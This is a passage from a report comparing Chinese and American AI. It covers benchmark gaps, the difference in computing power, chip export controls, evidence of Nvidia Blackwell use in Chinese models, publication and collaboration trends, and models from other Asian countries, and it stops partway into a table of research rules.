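The size of the gap varied greatly by subject. V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics competitions, where GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. V4 was much weaker on three other tests:

- On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, it scored 32 per cent against 71.
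- On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against 78.
- On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, it scored 46 per cent against 79.

CAISI estimated the gap in months by fitting a straight line through each country's successive best models and comparing the two lines. It concluded that V4 was about 8 months behind, roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own test results put V4 close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

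CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which implies a gap of about 6 months. On hacking tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a gap of about 4 months.

The gap had also varied by subject in CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025. Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament. But it scored 56 per cent on fixing real software bugs, while Claude Opus 4, then more than five months old, scored 67 per cent.

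### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI built some of the tests that count most against Chinese models, including PortBench, whose tasks it keeps private, so outsiders cannot check them. For V4, it ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the full score statistically. The published margin of error, 28 points either way for V4, doesn't account for how the result might change with another reasonable choice of tests. The one-parameter formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well.

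Commenters on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores differ from the official ones. CAISI reported 63 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79 per cent for GPT-5.5, while the official scores are about 69 and 85 per cent. CAISI says it averages the scores differently. Its scores for these American models are lower, so the difference does not suggest bias in their favour, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

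CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls and so has an interest in whether they appear to work.

Several of these objections have good answers. CAISI chose its set of tests before it saw the results. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. It keeps PortBench private so that developers cannot train on the tasks. CAISI chose the one-parameter formula because it was simple and predicted scores well. It also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to play down Chinese progress.

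### Other estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also uses item response theory. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each test's difficulty and how sharply scores on it rise with ability. Epoch AI has used the index to compare Chinese models with American ones, and has separately compared open-weight models with closed ones. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 drew on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers.

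For Kimi K3, scaling01 used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests chosen by a commercial testing firm, and their own estimate of K3's ECI. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The newest estimate, in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026), uses an index launched in October.

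| Source and date | Comparison | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data up to late 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, data up to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | Arena votes | 2.7 per cent difference in score |
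| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Time to reach the same scores | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | One-parameter IRT | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | One-parameter IRT | Level with a model about 6 months older |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months, or 2.9 by trend lines |
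| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | Estimated ECI | 4.4–5.3 months, or 6.1 by trend lines |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, hacking only | Two tests | "Significantly below"; no figure in months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one American model | Progress Index v1 | 93 days, about 3 months |

The Arena figure is hard to compare with the others because a percentage of a rating has no natural meaning. If the top rating is about 1,500, then 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so with a 40-point lead the American model would win about 56 per cent of the time against the Chinese one. People often cannot tell two good answers to an everyday question apart, so votes on such questions understate differences on hard tasks.

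### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends most on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, probably because developers of open models train on material containing public test questions or adjust their models until the scores rise. American companies do this too, but the researchers think they rely on it less because they have more business customers and more feedback from real use. The researchers suspect that the gap in practical work is even larger. The analysis covers open-weight models from every country, but restricting it to Chinese ones barely changes the results for the period since mid-2024.

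Some of the extra gap on private tests may not reflect a real difference in ability. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through American hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and has access to most of them, which could raise its models' scores. The team that found the 8-to-10-month gap lists both problems and says they would make the gap look longer than it is.

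What the tests cover matters almost as much, as the debate over Kimi K3 showed. Moonshot published results on 35 tests, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought K3 could cut the American lead to "weeks". But scaling01 noted that 24 of the 35 tests concerned images or agent tasks. None covered long texts, hacking or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

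The Artificial Analysis index leans the same way, with 58 per cent of its weight on agent tasks and short coding problems. scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness well but general ability poorly. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if the Artificial Analysis trend continued, but never on the ECI trend.

The ECI figure for K3 is uncertain too, because the writer calculated it from an incomplete set of results, some of them Moonshot's own. The 90 per cent interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Those two ends roughly match Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, so K3 could have been anywhere from three to seven months behind.

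The two governments' tests showed a wide gap in one specialised skill, turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 per cent on this exploit test, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI based their overall hacking score for K3 on the exploit test alone, so that score has a wide margin of error.

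None of these estimates can fully account for models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff started using a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and the company then gave access only to selected organisations. scaling01 suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models and that safety testing adds about a month to American release dates. If so, comparing releases understates the gap between the laboratories. Chinese companies may also have stronger unreleased models, but outsiders know even less about those.

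The December estimate of 93 days is the least well supported. EconoTimes does not name the American model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched or explain how the index behind the figure works. The same article says K3.1 Pro scores 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Moonshot had therefore not caught up by the end of 2026 on the index that was most favourable to it in July.

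The American frontier consists of only a few companies. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, which is about as far behind as most estimates put Chinese laboratories. In July, scaling01 found that Google was behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index.

Estimates of general ability deserve the most weight when they use private tests, which are harder for developers to prepare for. By those estimates, Chinese models in the first half of 2026 were roughly six to ten months behind American ones. The gap was much smaller in everyday coding and web design, where K3 ranked at or near the top.

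### The difference in computing power

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. OpenAI spent even more.

Individual training runs differ by a similar amount. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in pretraining as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, which for DeepSeek-V3 is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as much. It labels the GPT-5 figure speculative because OpenAI has not published one.

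Epoch AI reports that AI companies, including MiniMax and Zhipu, use most of their computing power for experiments and only a small part for final training runs. A laboratory with a tenth of the computing power can test fewer ideas and often cannot check whether a promising one still works at large scale. V3's cheap final run is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory can stay near the frontier with few chips.

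### What the chip controls restrict

The American rules of October 2022 applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links, which it could still sell to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the condition on link speed, which brought the H800 under the controls too. The US government has since changed the rules for weaker chips several times.

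Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H800, need an American licence for export to China. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* notes that nobody has reported such a licence. Smugglers bring some chips into China, and Chinese companies can still rent chips in other countries. For example, Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion.

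EconoTimes reported in late November 2026 that American limits on computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, until 2027. It added that Moonshot's "release gap" could grow from six months to twelve or more.

### Did scarcity help or hurt?

The best evidence that the chip shortage encouraged efficiency is DeepSeek-V3, whose engineers had to work around the H800's slow links between chips. Epoch AI argues more generally that a laboratory short of chips has good reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computation, while a company planning an enormous training run may prefer proven methods because failure would cost it more.

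But companies with plenty of chips also want to save money. Google's researchers were shrinking the KV cache in 2019, years before the export controls. Epoch AI notes that companies with abundant computing power developed modern language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with size and data) and reasoning models. Some inventions save more computing power at larger scale, so they most help the laboratories with the most chips. And when a Chinese laboratory publishes a method, American companies can use it on ten times as many chips.

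DeepSeek's cost advantage over a comparable American model is modest. CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper to use on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above. Prices may not match what the companies spend, but these figures give little support to the idea that a shortage of chips has made DeepSeek far more efficient than OpenAI.

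Epoch AI considers three ways a laboratory with fewer chips could keep up: inventing better methods, copying others' methods, and distilling stronger models. It judges that distillation helps most, but that all three together probably would not fully make up for a tenfold difference. It also thinks the gap in ability between American and Chinese models has stayed fairly steady because the gap in computing power has. It considers the gap in ability unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor and Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

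Chip scarcity seems to have influenced which problems Chinese laboratories chose to solve, and it probably slowed their overall progress. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can observe how they would have done with unrestricted access to chips.

### Nvidia Blackwell traces in Chinese models

DeepSeek may have trained V4 on Nvidia chips, though some people assumed that it used Huawei's Ascend chips because V4 runs on them. TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026) relays a Reuters report from February 2026, two months before V4's release, in which a senior US official said that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips. The official offered no technical evidence.

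Unemployment Labs published such evidence on 12 November 2026. A model's weights start as random numbers, which software generates from a value called a seed. The chip divides this work among its cores, so the same seed gives a different arrangement of numbers on chips with different core counts. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of their original values. The investigators recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for one that reproduced them.

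Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched versions with 148 cores, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash matched versions with 152. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips.

The statistical evidence is very strong. In a search of that size, chance alone should produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above the average, but the main matches were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For V4-Flash and K3, the investigators reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

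The method identifies the chip that created the starting weights. A company could in principle create them on one chip and train the model on others, though it would have little reason to. Chips rented in a Malaysian data centre would also leave the same traces as chips smuggled into Hangzhou, and Unemployment Labs says that its findings do not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

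If both companies trained on Blackwell chips, V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 of them and K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000, each for two to three months. These estimates are rough, and K3 could plausibly have needed anywhere from 1,000 to 8,000. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 Hopper chips, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. At about $70,000 per chip, the largest of these clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million.

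Developers do not need Blackwell chips to train a competitive model. In the newest Alibaba and Z.ai models whose chip traces the investigators could read, those traces matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips, yet CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 closer to the American frontier than DeepSeek's V4 was. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on other specialised AI chips, and the investigators found no traces of Nvidia chips in it.

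### Running DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips

Huawei's chips have a clearer role in serving models to users. At the start of December 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips for its own customers (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chu explains that the release matters to other Chinese companies because developers had long tuned such software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and left Ascend users to adapt it themselves.

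DeepSeek also published a comparison of Huawei's Ascend with an unnamed competing chip, reported in *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. Per card, Ascend handled about a third as much input and about 42 per cent as much output. An Ascend card earned 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, against 318 for its competitor. The difference in response time for users was smaller, with a typical wait for the first token of 277 milliseconds on Ascend and 205 on the other chip. DeepSeek can therefore offer a fast service on Huawei hardware, but it needs two to three times as many cards. Whether that is economical depends on the price of the cards. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind.

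Serving a model is easier to move to a new chip than training because the weights no longer change, so engineers can tune the software around them. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, says this in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). He expects that moving customers' requests to Ascend chips will free scarce high-end chips for developing the next models. If he is right, Chinese chips ease the shortage of training chips even when they are used only for serving.

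### What separate hardware means for reproducing research

The same weights can give different answers on different chips because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Chips and their software split up long sums differently. A tiny difference in the result can change which token a model picks, which then changes the rest of the answer.

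Such random differences mostly average out over thousands of test questions, but systematic faults do not. The early fault in Nvidia's software for running V4-Pro, for example, would have affected the results of any tester who relied on that software. CAISI guards against this by first reproducing one of the developer's own results, which it can do only when the developer has published enough detail.

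Researchers using different hardware can still share ideas, because the mathematics of latent attention or GRPO is the same on any chip. The code that makes such methods fast is much less portable, and it often determines whether a large experiment is affordable. DeepInfer's core routines are tuned to how Ascend chips calculate and exchange data, so they are of little direct use on Nvidia chips. According to 科技日报, DeepSeek has also held back some parts of its system, including the distributed cache and the software that balances work between groups of machines. Few Western laboratories are likely to buy Ascend chips to check its results, particularly since the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could breach American export rules. A Chinese laboratory with nothing newer than Hopper chips would also struggle to repeat an American experiment that depends on calculating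 with 4-bit numbers, because Hopper hardware does not support it.

Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public information about the training chips for more than 40 per cent of the models it examined. It also reports that models behave measurably differently when developers train them on one kind of hardware and run them on another. When the training chips are undisclosed, a researcher who gets a different result often cannot tell whether the method or the chip caused it. Chinese developers who disclose their hardware still mostly name Nvidia, but they increasingly combine Nvidia chips with Ascend ones.

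## Where AI research is done and how much of it is joint work

China now publishes more AI papers than any other country, and in 2025 it passed the United States at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. The United States still leads in most-cited papers and notable models. Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers have made up a smaller share of both countries' work since about 2019, though how much smaller depends on what they are compared with.

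### Papers and citations

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, puts China's share of the AI papers published in 2024 at 17.8 per cent. Europe had 11.1 per cent, India 7.6 and the United States 7.3. These shares are too low because the database gives no country for 39 per cent of the papers. If those papers have the same mix of countries as the rest, China's share is about 29 per cent and the American share about 12. The count covers only papers in English and gives minor papers the same weight as important ones.

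Citations give more weight to work that other researchers use. Chinese papers received 20.6 per cent of AI citations in 2024, European papers 19.5 per cent and American papers 12.6 per cent. The United States does better among the 100 most-cited AI papers. It contributed to 46 of those from 2024 and China to 41, compared with 64 and 33 for 2021. A joint paper counts once for each country, and the 2024 list may change as citations accumulate. Companies' share of the top 100 fell from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024, even though companies build nearly all the leading models. Highly cited papers therefore show little of what closed laboratories are doing.

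The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society based in New York, published about 40,000 articles in 2025. Its director, Scott Delman, told The Wire China that 40 per cent had a corresponding author in China, double the share in 2020. The corresponding author answers questions about the paper, so counting this way assigns most articles to a single country. The ACM also covers all of computing, and its figure reflects its own growth in China as well as that of Chinese research.

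Patents show the same contrast between volume and influence. China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12 per cent. But American patents received 52 per cent of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010, compared with 30 per cent for Chinese ones.

### Conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best work at selective conferences. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 papers in 2025 and accepted about a quarter. The Economist counted 2,152 lead authors based in China (about 37 per cent of the total) and 1,810 in the United States (about 31 per cent). China had not led before. The Economist's list has no separate entry for Hong Kong, whose researchers are probably in the Chinese total. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) also found that China had become the largest contributor.

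The result is less clear for ICLR, another leading conference, which met in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. The computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy analysed more than 5,000 accepted papers, and South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that his chart of the top 50 institutions spread widely on social media. Mainland China had 44 per cent and the United States 32 per cent. When Lopushanskyy divided credit for each paper among its institutions, China had 28.1 per cent and the United States 28.3 per cent.

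The first method gives every institution on a paper a full point. If three Chinese universities write one paper together and Stanford writes another alone, China gets three of the four points, although each country produced one paper. Splitting one point among each paper's institutions gives each country half the credit. The change in the ICLR result suggests that Chinese papers tend to list more institutions. Part of the change may also be because the second pair of figures seems to include institutions outside the top 50, and American research may be less concentrated in those 50.

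Conference organisers also choose a few papers for talks, known as orals, while most others appear as posters. According to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), Chinese institutions accounted for about 40 per cent of the affiliations on posters and 30 per cent on orals, while American institutions accounted for about 30 per cent on posters and 40 per cent on orals. Only 4 per cent of papers became orals, so the American lead in orals is based on a couple of hundred papers and depends on the organisers' judgement.

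Conference counts probably overstate China's position in the field as a whole. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, while many of the best American researchers work in companies that publish little. The 2025 figures also predate a March 2026 dispute over sanctions that led some Chinese researchers to avoid NeurIPS.

### Notable models

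Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation counts. The AI Index used a copy from February 2026, which listed 50 American, 30 Chinese and five South Korean models from 2025. Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models. Epoch AI keeps adding models to past years, which may explain the difference. The ratio of American to Chinese models is nearly the same in both versions.

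This measure includes models that paper counts leave out because their makers publish no research about them. But it favors companies that release many models. In 2025, OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. DeepSeek had four, as many as the South Korean company LG, though few people would say the two had equal influence on AI research.

### Where researchers train and work

MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's now-closed think tank, traced the careers of a sample of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022. The Economist did the same for 2025, using 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers. Both used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. The figures below for earlier years also draw on *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

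| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | about half |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | about 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | about 37% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who remained in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

China gained because it trained a larger share of the authors and more of the people it trained stayed. It also gained from researchers returning from abroad. Among Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree, 12 per cent had returned to China by 2019 and 28 per cent by 2025.

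American research still depends on people from China. About 35 per cent of the 2025 authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. The contributors included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers may be higher.

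Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were studying or working at American institutions, to see whether such researchers were leaving the United States. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked in companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

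The ten who went to China included Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI. His company went on to make some of the strongest open-weight models, but a headcount gives him the same weight as anyone else. Losing a few people can matter a great deal in a field where a small team can build a leading model.

The high rate of staying is consistent with the table, because the 100 researchers had arrived by 2019 and many had since found permanent jobs. The table also reflects younger people who chose not to go. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Even if fewer students arrive each year, the number of Chinese researchers in the United States can stay high for a long time before it falls.

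Stanford HAI reports a far steeper change, an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. But Zeki, which supplied the data, tracks people outside China, so the figure is better evidence that the United States has become less attractive to researchers from India, Canada or Germany than that it is losing Chinese ones.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

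The careers of DeepSeek's authors indicate how much a leading Chinese laboratory owes to foreign training. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, covers seven DeepSeek papers, up to V4, and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with career records, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had only ever held positions at Chinese institutions, and 80 had at some point had an American affiliation. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China.

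In the first version of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) found much the same pattern in DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 authors, 111 (55 per cent) had studied and worked only in China. Forty-nine had an American affiliation, but 31 of them had spent just one year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China could train leading AI researchers by itself and that American universities were preparing others who then went home.

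The numbers are probably less exact than they look, because they come from OpenAlex, a catalogue that infers which papers belong to which person, and many Chinese researchers share a name. Zegart and Johnston list current affiliations for DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. They also describe DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but in the usual accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and built his businesses in China. Some of these records probably belong to other people with the same names.

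Such mistakes tend to attribute foreign careers to people who never left China, so the true share of authors with purely Chinese careers may be higher than 53.5 per cent. The Economist looked at degrees and found that none of the core contributors to R1 had one from outside China. Mixed-up records could also inflate the citation counts of the 80 authors with American ties, whom the Hoover Institution calls the most accomplished in the pool. The study's main conclusion, that DeepSeek relied mostly on people trained in China, still holds and is if anything stronger.

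### How joint work has changed

The broadest data come from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that the Australian government set up. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* covers more than 7 million papers in 74 fields that ASPI considers critical, including AI. It found that American-Chinese collaboration grew for years, peaked in 2019 and then declined. Nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American researchers in 2016. That share has since fallen to slightly more than a quarter, although the United States is still China's largest partner.

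ASPI also calculated how intense the collaboration was for the amount of research being done:

I = C / √(R₁ × R₂).

The intensity of collaboration between two countries is C/√(R₁R₂), where C is the amount of joint work and R₁ and R₂ are the countries' total outputs. A paper by one American and one Chinese author adds more to C than a paper that also has three German authors. If Chinese output quadruples while American output stays the same, the square root doubles, so joint work must also double for the intensity to stay the same.

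By this measure, collaboration is returning towards its 2005 level. Kan and Meghjani's *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows* described it as the lowest in 20 years. That can only be true of intensity, because ASPI's figures imply that Chinese output in these fields grew about 15-fold between 2005 and 2024. Even if American output had not grown, the same intensity would now mean almost four times as many joint papers as in 2005.

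ASPI links the downturn to the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018 and mostly prosecuted academics. The timing fits, but the pandemic stopped most travel between the two countries soon afterwards, and better facilities at home gave Chinese researchers less reason to look for American partners. The trend data can't show how much each of these factors contributed to the downturn.

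Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney reached a similar result by analysing a different set of data, 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. She found that American-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, and told The Wire China that research networks were forming two clusters, one around each country. The Quincy Institute puts the peak of joint papers across all sciences at 2017, while Japanese government analysts, whose work ETO describes, found that the first annual fall in 28 years came in 2021. The databases and fields differ, so the exact year matters less than the agreement that growth ended between 2017 and 2021.

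WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of 5,290 papers at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 a year earlier. WIRED called the degree of collaboration surprising and fairly constant.

The share of the conference's papers that were joint work fell from 3.0 per cent in 2024 to 2.7 per cent in 2025, because the number of joint papers rose by 5 per cent while the total rose by 18 per cent. The drop is small enough to be chance.

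Joint papers are better measured as a share of papers with an American author than of all papers, many of which have no author in either country. WIRED does not give the number with an American author, but The Economist's count allows an estimate. If 31 per cent of the 5,290 papers had a lead author in the United States, that makes about 1,660, and others had an American author further down the list. Joint papers were therefore at most 8.5 per cent of the papers with an American author, or 5.3 per cent if half of all papers had one. Plausibly, one in every 12 to 20 papers with an American author also had a Chinese one. This suggests much more contact than the 2.7 per cent share of all papers does, but it is still low for two countries that together supply about two-thirds of the lead authors.

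WIRED's count may also be somewhat low, because the script used to produce it would miss a university's joint papers if it failed to recognise the university. The reporter, Will Knight, had OpenAI's coding model write the script, which searched the author lists for American and Chinese institutions, and he checked as many of the results as he could by hand.

Co-authorship data show where people work, not where they come from. When a Stanford student from Shanghai writes a paper with a professor there, the paper counts as wholly American. If the student then takes a job in China and the two write another paper, that one counts as joint. Some of today's joint papers therefore exist because people moved years ago, and a fall in the number of Chinese students in the US could reduce joint work years later.

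Researchers in China and the United States also use each other's models without writing papers together. WIRED found that Meta's Llama models were important to 106 NeurIPS papers with authors in China, and that Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with authors in the United States. Both figures are lower than the 141 joint papers, but each covers only one family of models.

### South Korea, the Emirates, India, Japan and Singapore

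South Korea has the largest presence at NeurIPS of any non-Western country except China. For the 2025 conference, The Economist counted 244 lead authors in South Korea, more than in Britain (230) or Germany (210). Singapore had 157, Japan 76, and India and the United Arab Emirates 28 each. India's number is low even though, by the AI Index's count, it publishes slightly more AI papers than the United States. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) singles out four institutions: KAIST in South Korea, two universities in Singapore, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, which opened only in 2019.

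Developers in these countries can train a model from scratch or continue training someone else's model on their own data. The second approach costs far less and is common for models meant to handle a national language well. Starting points vary even within one country.

| Country | Model and developer | Released | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A.X 4.0, SK Telecom | July 2025 | Qwen2.5 (Chinese) |
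| South Korea | K-EXAONE, LG | January 2026 | its own |
| Emirates | K2 Think, MBZUAI and G42 | September 2025 | Qwen2.5 (Chinese) |
| Emirates | K2 Think V2, MBZUAI | January 2026 | its own |
| India | Sarvam-M, Sarvam AI | May 2025 | Mistral Small (French) |
| India | Sarvam 105B, Sarvam AI | February 2026 | its own |
| Japan | Llama 3.3 Swallow, Institute of Science Tokyo and partners | March 2025 | Llama 3.3 (American) |
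| Japan | ELYZA-Thinking-1.0, ELYZA | May 2025 | Qwen2.5 (Chinese) |
| Japan | tsuzumi 2, NTT | October 2025 | its own |
| Singapore | SEA-LION v4, AI Singapore | August 2025 | Gemma 3 (American) |
| Singapore | Qwen-SEA-LION v4, AI Singapore | November 2025 | Qwen3 (Chinese) |

SK Telecom, MBZUAI and Sarvam AI have each released, within about a year, one model built on foreign weights and another trained from scratch. Governments have encouraged training from scratch. South Korea runs a contest to build a national model, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's entry used Qwen's weights for processing images. AI Singapore instead offers some versions of its model built on American models and others built on Chinese ones.

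A company that trains a model from scratch doesn't need another company's weights, but it can still rely on that company's ideas. SK Telecom's A.X K1, which followed A.X 4.0, copies much of DeepSeek-V3's layout, and Sarvam 105B uses DeepSeek's latent attention.

Researchers outside China also build on Chinese work. In March 2025, researchers at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore found two flaws in GRPO, DeepSeek's method for reinforcement learning. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token than short ones, which encourages the model to write longer answers when it is wrong. It also gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the two divisions that cause these flaws. They tested it on China's Qwen models, whose weights they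 could download without seeking permission.

Japanese researchers have built on closed American models too. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, worked with the University of British Columbia on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program and keeps the versions that work. In tests published in May 2025, the agent raised its score on a set of real software repairs from 20 to 50 per cent. It ran on Anthropic's Claude, which Sakana AI could use only as a customer.

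## Government and conference rules that restrict researchers

American and Chinese researchers often need permission to work together. The United States mainly restricts who may enter the country, receive public research money or use its companies' models, while China mainly restricts which people and technologies may leave.

| Rule | Who is bound | What it forbids or requires | Status in late 2026 |
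|---|---|---|---|
| China Initiative | People suspected of spying or stealing secrets for China | No new prohibition; gave such prosecutions priority | Ended February 2022 |
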